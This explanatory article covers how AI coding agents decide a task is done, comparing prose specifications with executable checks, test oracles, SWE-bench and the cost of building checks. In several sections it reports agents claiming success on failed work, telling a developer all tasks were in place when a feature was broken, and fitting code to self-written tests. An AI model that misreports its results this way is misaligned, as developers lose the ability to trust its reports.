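# Prose specifications and executable checks as the definition of done for automated agents

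## What it means for an agent's task to be done

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to change files, run programs or control machines, so that it can carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Anyone who gives an agent a task needs a way to tell when it is finished. Usually this is a prose specification, which describes the result in ordinary language. It can also be an executable check, or check for short, which is a program that accepts or rejects the result. Much of the literature calls this a verifier. Prose specifications range from a one-line message to the long documents of spec-driven development, the practice of writing out the requirements in full before the agent writes any code. Most of the evidence on how specifications and checks work together comes from software, where programmers have written programs to test other programs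 for decades.

### How the loop ends

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in. The software around the model sends it the user's request. The model replies either with a tool call, such as a command to run, or with a message to the user. After a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. In a coding task, the model usually edits some code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. The turn ends when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool.

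That basic loop requires no tests before the closing message. The run ends when the model judges that the work is complete, so that judgement is the working definition of success, whatever the instructions were.

Developers can let something other than the agent decide when a task is done. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met, and sorts them partly by how they stop. In an ordinary session, the model decides when to stop. With the /goal command, the user types a condition, and a second model judges whether it has been met each time the first tries to stop. According to Anthropic's documentation, this evaluator reads the condition and the conversation so far, then returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. If the agent has to continue,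 it uses the reason as guidance. The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can only judge what the agent has already put into the conversation. A user who wants a check that goes beyond the conversation can install a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish.

Suppose an agent is told that all tests in a certain folder must pass. In an ordinary session, the task is done when the model judges that they pass. Under /goal, it is done when the conversation appears to show that they pass. With a script, it is done when the test command exits without an error. If the agent ran the tests successfully and then broke one with a careless edit, it could still finish in the first two cases, where a model judges completion. With the script, the test command would return an error and the agent would have to keep working.

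Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, argues that designing this check is the hard and valuable part of setting up a loop, more than wording the instruction. Macedo also wants every loop to end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, so that an error or a spent budget never counts as success. Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 74% named their end states and half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as a program's exit code. Published loops are probably tidier than the ones people write only for their own use.

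An agent that decides for itself when a task is done may stop too early. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, and graded every step with checks that were mostly hidden from the agent. They also labelled a sample of 2,157 closing reports. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Only 3% cited the time limit. Steps reported as complete with no shortcomings failed 57% of the time, against 65% of all steps, so such a report was only weak evidence of success. Claude Opus 5.5 judged its own work better, with failure rates of 26% after such a report and 43% overall. These steps take hours and fail if a single check fails, so a developer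 with small requests would presumably see fewer failures of every kind.

The agents typically stopped once they passed the public tests or tests they had written themselves. In one run, an agent building a layout engine for web pages passed every public test but still sized floating elements wrongly. The public tests included 2 for that feature, and the hidden tests included 22. In another run, an agent building a mail server had the correct standard in its workspace but reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written.

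This also happens to ordinary users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes one in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify a piece of work item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that 10 of 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the column for it did not exist.

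In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code that makes robots handle objects, and they end each attempt by declaring whether it succeeded, without seeing the check's verdict. Three configurations claimed success on 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of the attempts they had failed. *Bounded Loops* (2026) draws on related work by Chen and colleagues, who found that systems reaching the goal about equally often could differ by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some agents had finished without recognising it, and others reported a success they had not achieved. *Bounded Loops* therefore gives the decision about whether the task is done to a check that the agent cannot write to. The agent's self-report then no longer matters, but somebody still has to measure how often the check passes bad work.

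### One request and the ways to check it

The request "On the accounts page, list customers alphabetically by surname" is a prose specification. A developer might turn it into a check that gives the page three customers, Young, Adams and Baker, and accepts the result if the page shows Adams, Baker, Young.

The source of the right answer in a test is called the oracle. Here it is the developer, who worked out the expected order and typed it into the test. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) uses a test that multiplying 2 by 3 gives 6 to separate two parts of a test. Calling the multiplication is the example, and comparing its output with 6 is a separate step. The two don't have to be used together.

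Suppose the agent's code silently drops one of any two customers who share a surname. The three test customers all have different surnames, so the check passes. This is a false accept, where a check passes a result that does not do what was wanted. The developer can catch the fault by adding a second Baker to the test data, but the expected list must then put one Baker before the other. Suppose the developer puts the older account first. The request didn't say how to order ties, so an agent that orders the two Bakers by first name has done what was asked but fails the check, which is a false reject. A faithful check would require exactly what the specification requires, and writing one takes some thought even for a one-line request. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these two errors a "miss" and a "false alarm", and treats oracles as useful aids that sometimes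 point to the wrong decision.

Comparing the page with a fixed list is only one form of check. In rough order of how much they can cover, the main forms are:

- An example test compares the result with a known answer for one input, such as the three customers above.
- A property is a statement that must hold for every permitted input, for instance that the page shows each customer in the database exactly once, and a program can try it on thousands of generated lists.
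- A formal proof establishes by logic that the code satisfies such a statement for all permitted inputs, including those nobody has tried.
- A rubric is a list of criteria that a model applies to the result, and it can include things no program computes, such as whether the page is easy to read.
- Human review can cover anything the reviewer thinks to look at, including whether an alphabetical list was a good idea in the first place.

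Macedo ranks checks by rigour, and the order is quite different from a ranking by coverage because wider coverage does not make verdicts more dependable. Deterministic checks come first, followed by rules applied to the text of the result, then slower evidence from tests and real deployment. A model's judgement comes fourth, and human approval comes last, as supervision rather than automatic verification. Model judges rank low because they are biased and sensitive to how the prompt is worded. If a loop cannot avoid using one, Macedo recommends a different model from the one that did the work.

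### The oracle problem

Software testers had trouble knowing the right answer long before coding agents existed. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs for which no oracle exists, or for which working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Scientific programs are an example, since people often write them to find an answer that nobody has. Weyuker observed that a tester without the answer can still recognise some wrong outputs. The testing site DevelopSense illustrates this with the cosine function, where an output of 4.2 for cos(72) must be wrong because cosine values lie between −1 and 1.

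*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle. The largest group, 317, used a formal specification. Another 245 derived the oracle from other sources, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. In 76 the oracle was implicit and caught only obvious faults such as crashes, and the remaining 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle. The counts come from keyword searches, so they are only a rough guide to how much work was done on each kind. When no automatic oracle suffices, the last resort in the survey is a person who knows what the program is supposed to do.

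The survey also gives the two kinds of error an exact form. Its "test oracle" is the whole procedure that accepts or rejects, so it takes in both the source of the right answer and the comparison. Let *a* be a record of the inputs given to a program and the responses observed. Let *D(a)* mean that the test oracle accepts *a*, and *G(a)* that *a* is in fact correct. Then

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever it accepts is correct.
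- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: it accepts whatever is correct.

A false accept therefore breaches soundness, and a false reject breaches completeness. A check can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but neither check is useful. Barr and colleagues hold that test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases. Measuring how often a check errs therefore requires a substitute for *G*, such as a more thorough set of tests or expert judgement.

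### How a SWE-bench task works

Many studies of coding agents take both their tasks and what they count as correct from the same benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It is built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue, and a programmer proposes a change to the code in a pull request, which the project's maintainers may merge. The researchers selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. They split each one into the new tests and the fix, which serves as the reference solution and is assumed to be correct.

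They then ran the tests twice, before and after applying the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks from about 93,000 pull requests. The two runs matter because a passing test proves little if it would have passed without the fix. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes this limitation in its own measure, since a successful test run does not establish that the tests expose the defect in question. Every SWE-bench task, by contrast, has at least one test known to fail while the issue is unresolved.

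The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests that will grade it; such tests are held-out tests. To score a result, the benchmark's software applies the agent's change and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the reference solution and passed after it, so they show whether the agent resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, and they show whether the agent broke something that used to work.

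The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The median task has an issue text of 140 words, a codebase of about 400,000 lines, one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In a typical task, then, the only evidence that the agent did what the issue asked is a single test, which a programmer wrote alongside one particular fix.

In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The set became a standard measure of progress, but in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, partly because of flaws in the tests.

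Held-out tests also let researchers study when agents decide to stop. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks and graded the intermediate versions of the code as well as the final one. After its own test run passed, the model Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent program, mini-SWE-agent, and 66% in another, SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, it mostly submitted the code it already had by then.

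Whether stopping earlier does harm depends on what the agent would have done with the extra time. The researchers write the change in the share of tasks solved as

Δ*Q* = −*r* · *u* · *δ*

where *r* is the share of runs that the stopping rule cuts short, *u* the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code afterwards, and *δ* the average net gain from such changes, counting repairs minus breakages. Early stopping cost SWE-agent 2.8 percentage points and mini-SWE-agent only 0.3, mainly because SWE-agent revised its code after a passing test in 40% of the stopped runs, against 10%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash *δ* was negative: its later changes broke more than they repaired, and it did better when stopped. A rule that waits for two passes on the same version of the code saved 23% of the cost in a fresh set of runs, with 1.0 percentage point fewer tasks solved. Yang and colleagues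 had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss before they ran the test, and the data were too noisy to rule out a loss of that size.

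## Deciding whether a check is worth building

A stopping rule based on tests needs tests to run, and everyday work often produces none. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 242 programming tasks from the records of real sessions between developers and coding agents in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*. In 57.9% of the tasks, the finished change touched no test file. Anyone who wants a check for work like that has to write it, which can easily take longer than looking at the result.

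Whether it is worth the trouble depends on the answers to five questions:

- Can a program work out from the result whether it is correct?
- Would competent judges agree on the verdict?
- How many attempts will there be to judge?
- How much harm does a wrong acceptance do?
- How much of the result's value lies in things a program can measure?

An attempt here means any result that somebody has to judge. This includes retries and later changes to the same code, since each could break something that worked before.

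### Tasks that are easy and hard to verify

A Sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification and points out that it varies a great deal between tasks. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

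1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through verification at the same time.
4. The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. Solutions to the same problem are easy to rank from better to worse.

Wei has training in mind, where a model makes many attempts and learns from the results of the checks. The requirements can be looser for a check that is only used to tell whether an agent has finished. Speed and the ability to run checks in parallel matter in proportion to the number of attempts, and ranking the attempts matters little when a yes or no is enough.

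The table gives rough ratings of how well the conditions are met by some of Wei's examples and by word2vec, a task written for Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents work on a simulated computer by typing commands.

| Task | Judges agree | Fast | Many at once | Low noise | Easy to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
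| Solve a Sudoku | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Write a data-processing program, with no tests available | yes | no | no | partly | partly |
| Write the same program, with thorough tests available | yes | yes | yes | mostly | partly |
| Train a word2vec model | mostly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Write an essay | no | no | no | no | partly |
| Devise a healthier diet | mostly | no | no | no | yes |

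The two rows for the data-processing program differ only in preparation. Without tests, a reviewer has to follow somebody else's code line by line, which takes about as long as writing it, but good test cases cut the review to seconds. Wei describes this preparation as doing some of the research in advance, and the time it saves is the main reason to build a check. Sometimes preparation covers only some of the possible answers. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players settles most answers, but somebody still has to look up the obscure ones.

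Word2vec turns words into lists of numbers so that arithmetic on the numbers reflects meaning. In a good model, "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should land near "king". *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes running this task 25 times. "King" was always among the top 75 results, but its rank varied from 1 to 40. A check that requires first place would reject many decent models, while one that accepts anything in the top 75 may let poor ones through. Bercovich, a reviewer for the benchmark, was never satisfied with the test.

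Some results are awkward to measure even though anybody could judge them at a glance. Another of Bercovich's tasks was to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and leave it at the login screen. The check searches the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 Windows files, compares a screenshot with reference pictures, requiring 85% similarity, and looks for an account picture that exists only if the setup scripts ran. The official benchmark left the task out because it took too long to run.

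An essay is harder still to check. A program can count the words and confirm that every quotation appears in its source, but more code won't settle whether the argument is good. The main difficulty in checking a new diet, such as Wei's "Eat only bison and broccoli", is time. Doctors could probably agree on what counts as healthier, but they would need years to find out whether the diet makes people healthier. A developer in a hurry would check the calorie count instead, but a diet can pass that check and still be bad for people.

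Before anyone writes a check, two people can separately judge the same ten results, which takes little effort and shows whether they agree. If their verdicts differ, they probably read the specification differently, and a check would enforce one reading without settling which was meant.

Wei's conditions are less helpful for judging value that nobody measures. One of Wei's examples is a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify what a visitor sees, but would not notice badly protected passwords or a database that loses photos under heavy load. The software engineer Dave Farley (2026), in *Vibe Coding Is Not The Best We Can Do*, observes that a bank needs a different level of security from a single-player game, so somebody has to state the level required. Otherwise, a check can pass without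 covering what matters most to the bank.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a person reviews every result by hand and a check would take over. The check pays for itself when

*n*(*r* − *c*) > *B* + *M* + *nD*

where *n* is the number of attempts, *r* the cost of reviewing one attempt by hand, *c* the cost of running the check once, *B* the cost of building it, *M* the cost of maintaining it over its life, and *D* the extra loss per attempt from the check's errors, compared with the reviewer's. The left side is the labour saved. The right side is what the check costs, including the damage it does by being wrong.

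Suppose a check takes 40 hours to build (*B*) and 10 to maintain (*M*), and reviewing each result without it takes half an hour (*r*). Running the check takes almost no time (*c*), and its errors add 0.1 hours of work per attempt (*D*). Over *n* attempts, the check saves time if 0.5*n* exceeds 50 + 0.1*n*, so it breaks even at 125 attempts. In general, the break-even point is (*B* + *M*) / (*r* − *c* − *D*). If *D* is at least as large as *r* − *c*, the check never breaks even.

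| Change to the example | Attempts to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 125 |
| The check's errors cost no more than the reviewer's (*D* = 0) | 100 |
| The check's errors cost three times as much (*D* = 0.3) | 250 |
| Review takes two hours (*r* = 2) | about 26 |
| Review takes a quarter of an hour (*r* = 0.25) | about 333 |
| Review takes six minutes (*r* = 0.1) | never |

*D*, the number of extra errors per attempt multiplied by the hours each takes to fix, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the check wrongly accepts two more results in every hundred than a reviewer would, and each takes five hours to fix, *D* is 0.1. If each of those two results instead deletes customer records and takes 500 hours to fix, *D* is 10, and the check should not make the decision alone.

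In that case the check can filter attempts before they reach the reviewer. It rejects the obvious failures, and a person reviews everything it accepts. If it rejects half of all attempts, it saves an average of a quarter of an hour of review per attempt and breaks even at 200 attempts, ignoring the working results it wrongly rejects. False accepts do no extra harm as long as the reviewer doesn't become careless because the work has already passed the check. For a bank, keeping the reviewer and breaking even at 200 attempts is much better than breaking even at 125 without one.

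Reviewers make mistakes too, so *D* can also be negative. A test applies the same condition every time and doesn't get tired or rushed, as an O'Reilly article on agent specifications points out. If the check's errors take up 0.1 fewer hours per attempt than the reviewer's, the break-even point falls to about 83.

In many teams, the alternative to a check is no review at all. Farley mentions somebody who estimated that their agents were producing 12,000 lines of code a day, which nobody can read properly. Without review, *r* is zero, and the check saves time only by catching faults that would otherwise get through. If it prevents half an hour of repairs per attempt, it recovers the 50 hours after 100 attempts.

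The formula leaves out the time an agent spends waiting. An agent that can run a check itself can retry immediately and repeatedly before a person sees anything. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) considers the slowest and costliest alternative, in which a person reads the changes, runs the tests and reports the bugs. For someone waiting for the result, a check may be worth having well before it has saved any labour.

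### What people have spent on building checks

Agent benchmarks are the best source of figures on how much work a check takes to build, because their makers often publish the effort involved. Those makers have unusually strong reasons to be careful, so they probably put in more work than an ordinary project would need. Most of the figures also cover the whole task, including the instructions and the simulated computer, not just the check.

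OpenAI's engineers carried out about 5,100 reviews, three for each candidate, to pick the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. That is about ten expert reviews for every task kept, and they only sorted existing tests into usable and unusable ones. OpenAI later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 difficult tasks, which took at least 828 more reviews, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

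Writing tasks from scratch takes longer. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, open-source maintainers spent 40 hours on each task in that coding benchmark. The 150 tasks therefore took about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false accept rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, so the work does seem to have produced better checks.

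Two of the makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through every task with a checklist and ran many agents on each one. In Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team*, Mike Merrill says this took hours per task, and Alex Shaw calls it "excruciating". The team badly wanted 100 tasks but released 89 because the others weren't good enough. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks and needed more than 100 contributors and reviewers. Each task went through a proposal, automatic checks, trial runs by agents and at least two rounds of human review.

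Outside programming, most of the work of building a check goes into finding people who know the job. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, used 71 experts. Its records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 rubric criteria, or around 31 per task. The final set has 406 tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) used 256 experts, many of them former bankers, consultants and lawyers. Experts who had not helped write the tasks did 96 of them from scratch to test whether they were possible and the rubrics were fair. This took an average of 1.37 hours per task, about 130 hours in total, and turned up a minor problem in 10% of the tasks.

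This work can cost much less if a model does most of it. For *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for personal assistants, a model wrote each task and repaired it an average of 2.67 times before people reviewed it. Each accepted task took one to two hours and cost $35 to $40. Osmani argues that agents have made tests, benchmarks and full trial runs cheap enough that developers should ask for more of them.

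Agents make it easy to write the code for a check, but the right answer still has to come from someone who knows it. Farley gives the example of a function called calculateTax that returns 50 times its input. A model given only this code can write a test confirming that the function multiplies by 50. The test would catch accidental changes in behaviour during refactoring, but it would also fail if someone corrected the calculation.

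Tests written by models also tend to need correcting. Lu and colleagues had a model write tests for each task, then ran them on deliberately broken versions of the solution and on the work of a second model that had not seen the original solution. Revising the tests based on these trials raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good results accepted and the share of bad results rejected) by 7 to 9 percentage points.

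A quick, rough check can still be a better choice than a careful one. Suppose it takes 2 hours to build and 1 to maintain, and its errors waste 0.3 hours per attempt, three times as much as those of the careful check in the earlier example. If review takes half an hour per attempt, the quick check breaks even at 15 attempts. The careful check saves more time overall only after 235 attempts. Most one-off requests to a coding agent need far fewer than that, so a developer with such a request should write the quick check or none.

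### What AI companies pay

AI companies buy tasks with checks for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Sellers deliver the tasks with an environment in which the model can act, such as a copy of a code project or a website. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy these tasks and environments for a report by the research group Epoch AI. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

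The environment can cost more than any single task. According to SemiAnalysis, a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack. But one environment can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the website costs $100 per task and the Slack replica $1,500.

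These sums look large next to the price of a quick review, but they are spread over many attempts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task in each training run and five runs over the task's life, which makes 320 attempts. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, computing costs $7.50 per attempt, or $2,400 per task. A task bought for $2,000 adds $6.25 to each attempt. Spending half an hour reviewing each attempt would take a person 160 hours. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in concluding that buyers should pay for good ones, but its arithmetic shows why companies that train models buy checks at prices that would make no sense for a developer with one bug to fix.

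Money alone doesn't solve every problem in building checks. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. They said it was easier to find experts than to manage them and make sure they didn't hand the work to a language model. Bercovich sees the same problem in the market for evaluation tasks, where sellers ship quickly and often skip thorough review of the checking code.

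### Keeping a check in working order

A check can break without anyone changing it. Six months after Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released, 28 of its 89 tasks had to be fixed, even though they had been carefully verified. According to the notes on version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026), nine had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as software that the agent downloads during the task. Eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task's instructions asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests were written for the dialect of a different system, Spark.

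In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re measured the effects of those faults. On the 28 tasks, 28.8% of the tokens in failed runs had gone into work that the repaired version shows to be solvable. Some agents' scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points after the repair, but the order of the 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). The faults therefore made little difference to somebody who only wanted to know which agent was best, but anyone using the same checks to decide whether a particular job was finished would have rejected good work at least some of the time on nearly a third of the tasks.

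Repairs continued in version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which fixed 19 tasks and removed 8 of the 74 in version 3.0. A November 2026 post in Snorkel AI's *Data development* series reports another round of fixes to the remaining 66. Several faults had passed every review before release. For example, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) describes tasks whose time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumes. Some faults appeared only when a reviewer ran tasks in parallel or back to back.

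Each repair can also invalidate old verdicts. Terminal-Bench therefore numbers its versions to show what users have to do after an update. If the instructions or the simulated computer change, users have to run the agents again. If only the check changes, they can regrade the old results, because the benchmark saves the files each agent produced. If neither changes in a way that affects the verdict, the old scores stand. An ordinary team can copy part of this by saving results as well as verdicts, so that it can correct a check and regrade old work without running the agents again.

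A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose a check has 52 tests, roughly the number in a typical SWE-bench task, and each wrongly fails once in a thousand runs, independently of the others. The check then rejects a correct result about 5% of the time. At one failure in a hundred, this rises to about 41%. Osmani warns that an agent may rerun a slow or unreliable check instead of fixing the problem. End-to-end tests, which go through a program as a user would, are especially likely to be flaky, so Osmani recommends a small number of them for the most important things users do.

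How much maintenance a check needs also depends on what it tests. Bercovich has seen tests that check for a particular software library the task never asked for, and tests that compare the text of the code with an expected version. Such tests fail when somebody solves the problem differently. The check for the accounts page in the earlier example would still work after a complete rewrite of the page, because it tests only the order of the names. It would need changing if the company decided to sort by account number, but then the specification would need changing too.

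### Prose as the program

Some programmers want to keep the prose and treat the code as disposable. Monperrus (2026) supports this view with an experiment in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, covering its commands, error handling and tool-calling loop. Claude Code turned the specification into a working program without any manual edits. That program then used the same specification to write another working version of itself. Monperrus concludes that engineers should keep the specification, review it instead of the code, and improve the program by editing the text, since they can regenerate the code at any time.

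An engineer can read a 926-word specification in under five minutes, and a sentence about what the program does stays true when a better model writes the code. Monperrus also suggests testing for vagueness by giving the specification to two engineers or two models separately and checking whether their programs behave the same from the outside. Where the behavior differs, the text is ambiguous.

The experiment produced only two programs, and Monperrus checked both by hand, which was sensible for so few. Monperrus acknowledges that only recent models can produce such programs, and that longer specifications may contain contradictions and need tests that cover more behaviour. StrongDM has published a specification for a similar purpose that is about 34,900 words long and would take far more than five minutes to read.

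Farley argues that the lasting artefact should be executable, because ordinary language is too vague to specify a program and the same prompt can give a different result each time. In Farley's proposal, the programmer describes the desired behaviour, including requirements for speed, security and reliability, in examples and rules that people can read and a machine can run. The AI then writes code to satisfy them. Farley compares this to the move from assembly language to modern programming languages. Programmers stopped reading the compiler's output once they had other ways to tell that it was right.

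Farley has the stronger argument if the code really is disposable. A team that regenerates its program after every model update has to verify each new version. Code that isn't regenerated needs far less verification, because an unchanged part that worked yesterday will usually work today. So the more seriously a team takes the idea that the specification is the program, the sooner a check saves more work than it took to build. Monperrus's own test for vagueness becomes such a check once somebody writes down the behaviour that the two programs should share.

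Monperrus is right about a different kind of project, with a short specification, a capable model and a result a person can inspect in a few minutes. Prose also records things that tests express badly, such as why a rule exists or what the program is not meant to do. The O'Reilly article recommends keeping those parts and deleting design notes that only repeat what the finished code does. Otherwise an agent may find two descriptions of the same feature, one out of date, and try to follow both.

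### When prose alone is the better choice

A prose specification is enough for a one-off task whose result a person can judge by looking at it. If a developer asks an agent to rename the headings in a report or draft a reply to a customer, reading the result takes less time than describing a check for it. The same is true of a throwaway script whose output is plainly right or wrong.

Prose is also better while people are still working out what they want. In the sessions that Lu and colleagues studied, 87.6% of the tasks depended on requirements that the user added, clarified or changed after the opening message. A check written at the start would have enforced a version of the task that the user was about to revise. For research or design options, the O'Reilly article suggests replacing a description of the outcome with limits: what must be true, what must not happen, what evidence the agent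 has to supply and which decisions stay with a person. Some of those limits are easy to check even when the outcome isn't. For example, an agent can be free to explore five database designs but be blocked from deleting the existing database.

The article recommends more structure for recurring tasks with a clear right answer, such as moving data between systems. It recommends the most structure where one agent passes its work to another, because the second agent will treat the first agent's misunderstanding as fact and build on it. A person who reads only the final result may never find out where the error began, so even a simple check on the format and contents of each handover can save a lot of searching.

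A developer can start with prose and review the results by hand, without having to predict the exact number of attempts. The review also shows what tends to go wrong. Osmani advises recording each mistake an agent makes, as a test or a rule in its configuration, so that it doesn't happen again. The first such test on the accounts page might take ten minutes to write and cover only the case of two customers called Baker.

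## Moving detail from the description into tests

A test with two customers called Baker settles one question that the request for the accounts page left open. Most requests leave several open, and a developer who wants tests to cover them can work in five steps:

1. Split the prose into acceptance criteria, single statements that are each true or false of a result.
2. Find the terms with more than one reading and have someone decide which reading is right.
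3. Mark each criterion as an example, a property, a structural rule or a matter of judgement.
4. Write positive cases, where a rule applies, and negative cases, where it looks as if it might apply but doesn't.
5. Trace both ways, from each sentence to its tests and from each test to its sentence.

### Seven decisions in eight words

The request "Merge duplicate customer records and keep the newest" states two criteria, that each customer ends up with one record and that this record is the newest. It leaves a third unstated, that no customer disappears. None of the three is ready to test, because somebody still has to answer at least seven questions.

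| Question | Possible readings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| What makes two records duplicates? | Same e-mail address, or same name | Same e-mail address |
| Does letter case count? | "Ana@" and "ana@" differ, or match | They match |
| What if the address is missing? | Blanks match each other, or match nothing | They match nothing |
| What does "newest" mean? | Created last, or updated last | Updated last |
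| What if the dates are equal? | Keep the lower customer number, or the higher | The higher |
| What does "merge" mean? | Delete the older record, or first use it to fill gaps in the newer one | Fill gaps first |
| What order do the results come in? | By date, or by customer number | By customer number |

These decisions would suit a shop whose customers log in with an e-mail address, but a charity that keeps one record per household might choose differently. An agent with an independent 90% chance of guessing the intended reading of each question would get all seven right less than half the time. Some wrong guesses also do much more damage than others. A program that simply checks whether two e-mail addresses are equal would treat two blanks as a match, so it would merge every customer without an address into a single record.

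A model can help find the questions. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that build operating systems. One of them reads the existing code, asks the developer about unresolved requirements, and rereads the code after each answer, until the two agree on what the developer wants. Models have more trouble noticing that an ordinary word is ambiguous. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify instructions, includes a task to "organize" a list by its id, which could mean sorting or grouping. In single exchanges, every model scored lowest on ambiguous terms, although the gap was small for GPT5-Coder, which scored 0.918 on them and 0.945 when the goal was missing.

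The answers have to come from a person. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. A model can draft the specification and look for gaps in it, as SE-ML's *Specification-Driven Development* recommends, but the developer should decide what the task is. For the customer records, even the developer may have to ask someone in sales whether two people can share an address.

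### From decisions to tests

The following six records are enough to test every decision in the table. Higher customer numbers belong to records created later.

| Number | Name | E-mail | Phone | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Silva | ana@example.com | – | 9 May |
| 2 | Ana Silva | Ana@example.com | 555-0101 | 3 March |
| 3 | Ben Okoro | – | 555-0102 | 1 April |
| 4 | Ben Okoro | – | 555-0103 | 2 April |
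| 5 | Cleo Marsh | cleo@example.com | 555-0104 | 7 June |
| 6 | C. Marsh | cleo@example.com | 555-0105 | 7 June |

The correct output is records 1, 3, 4 and 6, in that order, with Ana's phone number copied from record 2 into record 1. Changing any one of the seven decisions changes the output, so the example is a compact way to show an agent all of them. It is a poor diagnostic test, however, because a failure could come from any of the seven rules. Separate tests with two records each make the cause obvious.

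The two Bens are a negative case because they share a name and both lack an address, so a carelessly written program would merge them. Other useful negative cases are "ana@example.com" beside "anna@example.com", and a list with no duplicates, which should come out with the same contents. An empty list should produce an empty list, but a file in the wrong format should produce an error.

An agent can understand the difference between malformed input and valid empty input and still get it wrong in code. In one task in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a study of how agents clarify incomplete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that malformed data should raise an error and that a valid empty history should return empty results. But its code converted the input to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so no error was raised. In another task, the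 same model left a rule out of its answer but implemented it correctly. Asking an agent to repeat a requirement is therefore a poor substitute for testing its code.

Six records cannot cover everything. No address occurs three times, for instance, and a program that handles only pairs would pass. Four properties cover lists of any length:

- No two records in the output share an e-mail address, ignoring letter case.
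- Every address in the input is still in the output, ignoring letter case.
- Every record without an address comes out unchanged.
- Running the merge a second time changes nothing.

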